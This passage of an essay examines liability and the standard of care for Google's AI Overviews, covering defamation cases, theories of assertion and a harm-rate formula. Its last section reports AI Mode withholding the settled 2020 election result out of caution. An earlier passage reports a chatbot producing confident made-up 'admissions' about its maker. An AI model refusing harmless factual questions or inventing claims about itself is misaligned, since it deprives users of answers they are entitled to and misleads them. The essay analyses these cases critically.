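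Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice. Thomas Durkin, the federal judge in Illinois, let part of the case go ahead on 14 September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint a month later, but his claims remain unproven.

If Keene's account is right, the repeated claim about a life sentence is his best evidence, because Google had acknowledged the same mistake a year earlier. It would be harder to show that anyone knew the remark about guns was false, since a person can know that Keene didn't murder anyone without knowing whether he sold guns. Telling Google about one error warns it that its answers about Keene are unreliable, which would help to prove negligence, but it doesn't prove that anyone knew the next error was false.

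Google might also say that it tried to fix the problem and failed, which sounds more like incompetence than recklessness. But Google can stop showing overviews for a person's name, as it did for some health queries. If it kept showing them after it knew a repair had failed, that would be much easier to call reckless.

The person who complains may also be lying. Newspapers don't have to believe every denial, and Google shouldn't remove a true statement just because its subject dislikes it. Wolf River's denial was easy to check because the attorney general had published the names of the companies he was suing.

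Starbuck's case shows how little a plaintiff may need at an early stage. He complained publicly in December 2023 about false statements from Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and exchanged emails with a Google employee. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements from the following weeks, including one that he had shot a man in the leg. The judge had not seen the letters, but found it possible that they identified the same claims and that the responsible people at Google had read them. In Delaware, that possibility was enough for her to reject Google's motion on 24 July 2026. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence.

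He also relies on what he calls admissions in the output of Google's AI, supposedly that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it. The judge, applying a very lenient test, refused to rule this out before seeing any evidence, and it would be unwise to read more into her decision. Language models readily produce confident-sounding figures about things they have no record of, and a chatbot's output can't be expected to contain reliable information about its maker's intentions.

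Google argued in Keene's case that its overviews were not statements of fact, partly because of a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes". Judge Durkin found that the parties disputed whether the disclaimer had appeared. The Delaware judge likewise wanted evidence of what users had seen. Disclaimers may still help Google later, as they helped OpenAI against Walters. They seem less persuasive where people acted on the answer, as the First Nation did when it cancelled MacIsaac's concert.

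### Should companies have to stand by their summaries?

In June 2026, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders used the Munich ruling to argue for liability. They point out that a telephone company is not responsible for what callers say, but a newspaper is responsible for what it prints. They liken AI Overviews to the newspaper because the AI rewrites other people's words and exercises editorial discretion. Google would be liable for inaccuracies if it hired people to write the summaries, so they argue that it should be equally liable when it uses software.

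Schneier and Sanders's best argument is that the law would encourage companies to replace writers, lawyers or doctors with AI if doing so let them escape responsibility. They cite Air Canada, which argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" after the bot had promised a customer a discount. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

However, the comparison with human staff supports a weaker conclusion than they suggest. An American newspaper is not liable for every inaccuracy, and a doctor who gives wrong advice has committed malpractice only if a competent doctor would have done better. Under equal treatment, Wolf River would have to prove negligence, and Keene would have to prove actual malice. Making Google liable for every false and damaging statement, however careful it had been, would treat it more harshly than a newspaper.

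The strongest objection to strict liability is that it would suppress useful answers. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will become cautious and stop naming ambiguous businesses. This is plausible because Google earns very little from one overview about a local solar company, but a false one could cost it millions. The cheapest precaution would be to show no overview whenever somebody searches for a company's name and "lawsuit".

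That would also remove accurate warnings about companies the attorney general actually sued, such as Avolta Power. A homeowner who signed with a dishonest installer because no warning appeared could not sue Google for failing to provide one. Strict liability would therefore push Google only toward withholding answers, even when the public would be better off with them.

Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses of AI may stop being commercially viable, and write, "We're OK with this outcome." They accept this too quickly, although a search engine without AI overviews could still provide links. A homeowner who looked up Avolta Power could still find the KROC article and the attorney general's announcement. People who can't easily read through several pages would lose more, as would small businesses that AI answers stopped recommending because their names resembled someone else's.

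A negligence rule would avoid much of this loss. Google could keep publishing accusations that its sources clearly supported and withhold those that failed a reasonable check. Some people would still be harmed by false statements that no reasonable check would have caught, and Google would not have to compensate them.

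## Does stating an answer raise the standard? The arguments

The case for holding AI Overviews to a higher standard than links usually starts from what it means to assert something:

1. To assert a claim is to vouch for it.
2. Anyone who vouches for a claim owes the listener knowledge, or at least good grounds.
3. A search engine vouches for the sentences in its overviews.
4. It therefore owes readers knowledge of those sentences, or good grounds for them.

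By this reasoning, Google needs grounds for the claim that grapes are safe for dogs if it states this in an overview, but not if it only lists a pet blog that recommends them. Most of the dispute is about how much responsibility a speaker has for accuracy and whether Google, or its software, asserts anything.

### How much a speaker owes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes normative theories, which hold that certain rules are essential to asserting, much as rules are essential to chess. The best-known rule, which Timothy Williamson defended in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), is to assert something only if you know it.

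His evidence comes from ordinary conversation. If someone says the shop is open, it is fair to ask "How do you know?", even though the speaker never claimed to know. "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd. And someone who hasn't seen the lottery draw shouldn't flatly tell a friend "your ticket lost", even though it almost certainly did.

The lottery example applies to overviews. Suppose Google's tests show that 91% of its answers are right. Google still couldn't justify stating a particular answer flatly on that basis alone, just as the friend can't justify announcing the result from the odds. Google also needs something that connects this answer with the facts, such as a reliable page that confirms it.

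Knowledge requires truth, so every false assertion breaks Williamson's rule, although a careful speaker may not deserve blame. Jennifer Lackey proposed a weaker rule in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), under which a speaker needs only grounds that make belief reasonable, and must speak partly because of those grounds. She imagines a teacher who privately believes in creationism but teaches evolution because she recognises that the evidence supports it. The teacher doesn't believe that evolution is true, so she doesn't know it, but she seems to be doing her job well.

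In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern defends a norm of assertion that requires speakers only to believe what they say, and considers the trade-off between being accurate and being informative. A speaker who never risks being wrong will seldom say anything very useful.

Lackey's rule seems the best fit for a search engine. It allows for honest mistakes, and it depends on the quality of the speaker's grounds rather than the speaker's beliefs, which helps when the speaker is software. In practice it would resemble the negligence standard in American defamation law. It would still require more of Google than listing links did.

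### Can software assert, or does Google assert through it?

The third premise is harder to defend. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that real assertion involves deciding whether to say what one believes. A machine that simply prints its internal state can break down but can't lie, so he thought it asserted things only in an impoverished sense.

Freiman and Miller (2018), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, propose a compromise called quasi-testimony, which lets us say that a device testifies under some conditions without treating it as a person. They list four differences between machine and human testimony. Machine assertion is not playful, it follows a script and works only in a narrow context, machines make different kinds of errors from people, and they lack the moral worth of a human witness. The point about scripts fits language models poorly, because they can write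 about almost anything. The point about errors fits them better. Freiman and Miller observe that automatic error checks look for irregular data but don't test whether the data make sense. A recommendation to eat one small rock a day could pass such a check because it is grammatical, has a source and contains nothing irregular.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can assert only if its output has the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model further trained to be correct or well grounded may meet it, but still fails the second. Their reason, quoted in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, is that such systems have no interests, so losing credibility isn't bad for them.

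Gemini presumably falls into the second group. But the difficulty largely disappears if Google itself is the speaker, because Google can lose customers, reputation and lawsuits. Butlin and Viebahn also discuss "proxy assertions", which people make through an AI system.

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, worked out this idea before modern chatbots existed. He divides the speaker's role between the machine, which supplies the words, and a person or company, which is responsible for them because a machine "cannot vouch for its own reliability". He compares this to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. Lisa chooses the brand and talks to the shopkeeper, but anyone who wonders why the family bought that flour should ask Bart.

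Nickel gives the example of asking Google Maps for directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk. The software produces a long set of instructions that no engineer wrote and perhaps nobody has ever considered, yet they are useful only if somebody takes responsibility for them. Nickel also foresaw that companies might try to avoid responsibility for what their software does. He imagined an airline whose ticket-selling system misses a price rise, and which then claims that the sales don't count because they didn't reflect its intentions. Air Canada later tried a similar excuse for its chatbot and lost, a case that *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* cites as a lesson for other companies.

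Nickel classed summarising software as a medium, like a telephone, rather than an author, because in 2013 it drew no conclusions beyond its sources. It mostly picked out whole sentences from a text and tidied them up. By the same test, many overviews now count as authored. The Munich overview, for example, connected two publishers with companies that no cited page had linked to them. An overview that closely paraphrases one page is still closer to a medium, so whether Google is "speaking" may vary between overviews.

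Löhr rejects the proxy theory for advanced chatbots. He imagines a future home assistant, "Alexa 2.0", that learns from its owner and whose manual warns that it will make mistakes for about a year. If it wrongly says the sun is shining, he thinks it would be odd to resent Amazon, which sold a learning machine that is working as described. He calls this a speech act responsibility gap, meaning that somebody ought to answer for the false statement but no human or company is a fitting candidate. He suggests we may need to extend our idea of responsibility to the chatbot itself.

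This is a reasonable description of Löhr's imaginary assistant but a poor one of an AI Overview. Google runs the overview system, chooses when to show an answer, and can change or remove it for everyone. Readers don't buy their own copy and train it at home. Löhr accepts that companies are responsible for some of what their chatbots produce, such as racist remarks, because they can fix the problem. Google can often fix an overview too. Making the software responsible would also do nothing for the dog's owner, who can't get a meaningful apology from Gemini.

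The best version of the third premise is that Google makes assertions through its software. This is plausible, but it depends on a theory of proxy speech that philosophers still dispute. Ideally, a duty to readers would not depend on resolving that dispute.

### Inviting people to rely on an answer

If a railway station clock runs ten minutes slow, passengers who miss their trains because of it have a fair complaint against the railway company, even though a clock, on most views, asserts nothing. The company put the clock there for people to use and knew that they would.

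The same reasoning applies to overviews. Readers treat the text much as they would information from a knowledgeable person, and Google has encouraged this by promising to "take care of the legwork". It also earns money from the pages on which overviews appear. A company that invites people to rely on something, benefits when they do, and can foresee that errors will hurt some of them should take reasonable care to prevent those errors. This argument doesn't require Gemini to have beliefs, or even its sentences to have meaning. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that such sentences strictly have no meaning but that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them, in which case people can also gain false beliefs from them.

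Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. This may describe someone chatting with a bot for fun well, but a person who wants to know whether to ring the vet is not engaging in make-believe.

Google's AI overviews are hard to avoid. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a risk assessment by an American children's advocacy group, notes that overviews appear automatically and that users can scroll past them but can't turn them off. It also cites a survey in which 75% of American teenagers and preteens used AI answers in search results. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) mentions a setting for people who want only web links, but reports that parents and schools cannot switch the AI features off. A child who types a question into the search box on a school laptop has therefore not chosen to use AI, as an adult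 who seeks out a chatbot has.

The duty covers only reliance that Google could expect from a sensible reader, which includes trusting a dose or a date but probably not following advice to eat a rock. It requires Google to take care, but not to guarantee that every answer is true. Google also invited people to rely on its rankings, so the argument supports a higher standard for overviews only to the extent that people rely on them more.

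### What readers lose when they stop comparing sources

*Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) breaks a search into four steps: wording the query, choosing sources, reading them, and combining what they contain. With ranked links, the search engine suggested sources and the reader did most of the rest. When a system writes the answer, it also does the choosing, reading and combining. It seems fair that the company running the system should take on some of the responsibility for mistakes in those steps.

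*Situating Search*, a 2022 paper by Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington, responds to proposals, mostly from Google, to turn search into a conversation with a language model that sounds like an expert. The paper argues that people search for many reasons. When a company takes over the steps between a question and its answer, it argues, people can find it harder to check information, learn to judge sources, and come across something useful by accident, even if the company performs those steps well.

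They borrow a distinction between looking up a fact, learning about a subject and investigating a question. "How tall is Mount Fuji?" is a lookup, and a single answer works well. But a hiker who asks "I've hiked Mount Adams, so how should I prepare for Mount Fuji?" may not yet know what to ask, and reading several pages could show them that the season matters more than their boots.

In *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search*, a 2022 University of Washington interview, Bender described a friend who waited on hold for a long time, only to reach a nurse who couldn't help because the friend was on the wrong medical plan. Bender said a page of links would have quickly shown that there were different plans. The answer that led to the call may have been accurate for somebody, but it didn't show that the reader first needed to know about the different plans.

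*Answer Bubbles* (2026) adds that different systems can construct answers to the same question differently, and that someone who reads only one answer has no way of knowing this. A reader of ranked links also saw only one engine's choices, but those choices included several sources.

Parts of Shah and Bender's paper are now out of date. They criticised language models as unreliable sources partly because the models only manipulate the form of language, but overviews now work from retrieved pages. They also complained that nobody had asked for a search engine that answers like an expert. Billions of people now use one, but that is weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because overviews appear whether or not people want them.

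They are still right that if readers no longer see that sources disagree, better fact-checking won't show them. *Blending Queries and Conversations* notes that many people overestimate their ability to judge whether information is credible, and that removing cues such as the source could make this worse. That doesn't mean Google must make everybody do research, since someone who wants the height of a mountain doesn't need to discover other things by chance. But where readers stop comparing sources, they also stop catching errors, which is a reason for Google to make fewer of them.

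### "Compared to what?"

A defender of overviews can accept most of this and still deny that the standard should rise. If people would otherwise have clicked on a worse page, even a fallible summary leaves them better off. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, urges anyone judging a chatbot to ask "Compared to what?" Google makes this kind of comparison when it claims that overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets.

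Tappin's question is the right one for deciding whether overviews should exist. If Google removed them, nobody would become better informed by landing on the pet blog. But the answer surely depends on the kind of query. A summary could be much better than the first page of results for a query about pensions, and much worse for one about drug doses.

The comparison also leaves open how careful Google should be. A surgeon must still count the swabs even if patients do better with the operation than without it. Similarly, if Google could easily have prevented a false answer, the reader who received it has grounds to complain even if the average reader gained from the feature.

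### Do warnings and links lower the claim?

Speakers can give information without fully vouching for it. A person who says "I think the chemist closes at six, but ring them" is being useful but promises less than one who says "It closes at six." Google links to its sources and warns that its AI answers may include mistakes, so one could argue that it also promises less than someone who states an answer without qualification.

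But putting the same warning under every answer doesn't make any particular answer a guess. Historians often write in the preface that some errors surely remain, and readers still take each sentence in the book as the historian's assertion. Most readers already know that overviews contain errors, and they can't tell from a general warning which answers to doubt. If they checked every answer because of the warning, they would lose the time that overviews are supposed to save, as the Munich judges pointed out when they rejected a similar defence.

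A warning is more effective if it reaches readers before they act and helps them decide what to do. "Sources disagree about whether feta is safe in pregnancy, so ask your midwife" makes a weaker claim because it changes the answer itself. Putting "according to a comment on Reddit" before advice about glue does the same. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain makes a modest claim that people can use, while one who always forecasts rain and adds that forecasts can be wrong does not. If Google wants to be held to a lower standard when its answers are uncertain, it can state the uncertainty in the answers. Some answers would be less satisfying as a result, but that is acceptable.

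Links are a better safeguard than the general warning because they let readers check a particular statement. But in AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*, Shah says that links can make matters worse by giving "a false sense of validity". Grossman and colleagues cite earlier research on generative search engines in which 25% of citations did not support the sentence beside them. Few people click on the links. In the audit of health questions, well-grounded answers were no more accurate than others. A link therefore reduces Google's responsibility mainly when it leads to a page that would correct the mistake and a reader has some reason to open it.

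### A simple test

A search engine is also responsible when it only links to a page. Its ranking implies that the top pages are worth reading, and students in the experiment by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues trusted the ranking too much. If a search engine's duty comes from people's reliance on it, and people rely on both links and written answers, the question is how much more accurate a written answer has to be.

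A little arithmetic helps. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers that readers catch before acting on them, and *h* the average harm from an error that nobody catches. The expected harm per answer is then:

*e*(1 − *c*)*h*

Use 1 for links and 2 for written answers. If an uncaught error does equal harm in both formats, *h* cancels out, and written answers do no more harm than links as long as their error rate stays at or below:

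*e*₂ = *e*₁(1 − *c*₁) / (1 − *c*₂)

As an invented example, suppose people who use links would settle on a wrong answer 10% of the time but catch half of those errors, perhaps because the next page disagrees. Suppose they catch only 10% of the errors in written answers. Written answers could then be wrong at most 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.90, or about 5.6%, of the time without leaving people with more uncaught errors than links do.

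Over a thousand questions, links would lead to 100 errors, and readers would catch 50 and believe the other 50. Written answers with an error rate of 5.6% would contain about 56 errors, but readers would catch only about six and believe 50. Written answers would therefore need an error rate little more than half that of links to mislead readers no more often.

The result depends heavily on how much checking people really did with links:

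| Errors caught with links | Errors caught with written answers | Permitted error rate, if links are wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 30% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 43% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

This argument for a higher standard depends on readers catching more errors with links than with answers, so it matters whether many people ever read ranked links carefully. As the table also shows, Google can either make fewer mistakes or help readers catch more of them by placing links well, showing disagreements and writing specific warnings.

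Nobody has measured the catch rates. The low click rates can't replace *c*₂, because the source may contain the same mistake and a reader may reject advice to eat rocks without clicking. In the experiment by Bink, Risius and colleagues, 43.2% of people shown a false overview still gave the right answer. Some may have known it already or guessed, but the figure suggests that 10% could be too pessimistic.

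The test leaves out the time people save and the benefit of correct answers, including to those who would have found nothing by themselves. It treats an omission as harmless unless someone counts it as an error. It covers harm to readers but not to a solar company that a reader wrongly takes for a fraud, unless *h* includes other people's losses. It also leaves out Shah and Bender's worry about people losing the habit of judging sources.

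Multiplying averages can also mislead, because believable errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and may well do more harm. An engine that eliminated only its absurd errors would greatly lower its error rate but help readers less than that drop suggests.

Even a reliable result would only show when overviews do no more harm than links. Meeting that standard might not be enough if Google could easily do better.

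### Four possible standards

| Standard | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the top links | Readers end up with no more false beliefs than if they had used the links | Asks little where the links are bad |
| Faithful to the sources | The cited pages support every claim | Allows Google to repeat a source's mistakes |
| That of a reference work | Qualified people check the text before publication | Impossible for most queries |
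| Scaled to the stakes | More care where an error could do more harm | Google must recognise which queries are risky |

A strong argument for requiring summaries to do no worse than the top links is that Google could hardly call this standard unfair. Properly applied, it accounts for how many errors readers catch, so it is stricter than matching the links' accuracy. But it is hard to measure, and it fails on questions with no good pages. If the best link for a query about eating rocks is a satirical article, an equally bad summary would meet it.

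Faithfulness is easier to test, because software can compare a claim with its source page. It is also close to Google's stated purpose for overviews, and it would have prevented the errors about Obama, Wolf River and the Munich publishers. But the overview that recommended eating a rock a day came close to being faithful, and an answer could be faithful while leaving out the one fact a patient needed. Faithfulness is a sensible minimum for every overview, but it can't be the whole standard.

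People who compare overviews to encyclopedias are right that both state facts in the same confident voice. But an encyclopedia's editors choose their subjects and can spend weeks on an article. Google answers questions that nobody has asked before, and it would answer very few if it had to wait for an expert each time. It could still copy some encyclopedia practices at reasonable cost, such as a working way to report mistakes, a public record of corrections, and human review of answers to common questions about subjects like poisoning.

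Scaling care to the stakes makes the most sense as an addition to faithfulness. In the formula, the same error rate does a hundred times the damage if *h* is a hundred times larger, so reducing errors about warfarin deserves more effort than reducing errors about music awards. Google already accepts this principle for other people's pages in its rules on "Your Money or Your Life" topics. Recognising a risky question is the difficult part, as the feta query showed, and a company that can't do it reliably will be tempted to treat whole subjects as dangerous.

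### When AI Mode would not say who won an election

On 28 October 2026, days before the US midterm elections, Google's AI Mode did not give some users the name of the winner of the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden won, with 306 electoral votes to Donald Trump's 232. TheWrap's *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (2026) reports that in TheWrap's tests, AI Mode referred users to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission. Google's separate Gemini chatbot answered correctly.

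AI Mode answered inconsistently. According to UA.News' *Google AI Mode in the US avoided answering about the 2020 election*, a journalist at the technology site Ars Technica also got no direct answer about the 2012 or 2024 elections, but got correct answers about the others since 2000. Colleagues got different results. Asking again sometimes produced an answer, and so did connecting through Taiwan, Russia, France or Canada.

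Trump still disputes his defeat, and 11 days earlier he had boasted at a rally that Google now flattered him. IBTimes UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'* found no evidence linking this to the missing answer. When users asked AI Mode for a reason, it cited strict "safety filters", but language models are unreliable at explaining their own behaviour. On 29 October, Google said that its systems check election answers against news articles or Associated Press data for recent elections and against historical records for older ones, and that there was "a technical gap with 2020". Some Senate races in 2022 had the same problem.

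If that is right, Google had roughly the kind of check that critics ask for. The software looked for confirmation, didn't find it where it was supposed to look, and withheld the answer. The formula would give this a perfect score, because a withheld answer adds no errors. A standard that counts only errors will therefore always favour withholding answers, so it also needs to count the questions that an engine could have answered well and didn't.

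Declining to answer can also mislead. The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that listeners draw conclusions when a helpful speaker gives less information than they asked for. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody asks where John spends the summer, hears "Somewhere in Canada", and concludes that the speaker doesn't know exactly where. Once Google answers most questions directly, people will likewise look for a meaning when it doesn't. Somebody who asks AI Mode who won the 2020 election and is told to consult official records could conclude that the result is in doubt, as Trump has been claiming. A page of links to the same records wouldn't suggest this, because people don't expect a list of links to answer the question.

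This is worse when a search engine answers some questions but not similar ones. The Independent found that Google showed no overview for a search about whether Trump was in cognitive decline, but produced one when the reporter replaced Trump's name with Biden's. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the AI features "won't show a response to every query". Google may have had an innocent reason, but a reader who saw both results could fairly suspect otherwise.

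In 2024, Google's Gemini declined to answer questions about elections. PJ Media's *Google and Microsoft Chatbots Can't Answer 'Who Won the 2020 Election?'* (2024) quotes Google's explanation that it was acting "out of an abundance of caution". Refusing to predict a close race, or to name a polling station from an old page, would be prudent, but a certified result from years ago carries almost no risk of error, so withholding it protects nobody.

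The damage in October was probably small. Anyone who followed the link could find the result, and Playtech's *Gafa Google AI Mode* (2026) found soon afterwards that AI Mode named Biden. By then Google had conceded that the earlier response was not helpful enough. Failing to answer a question about an overdose, without providing a useful link, would be more serious.
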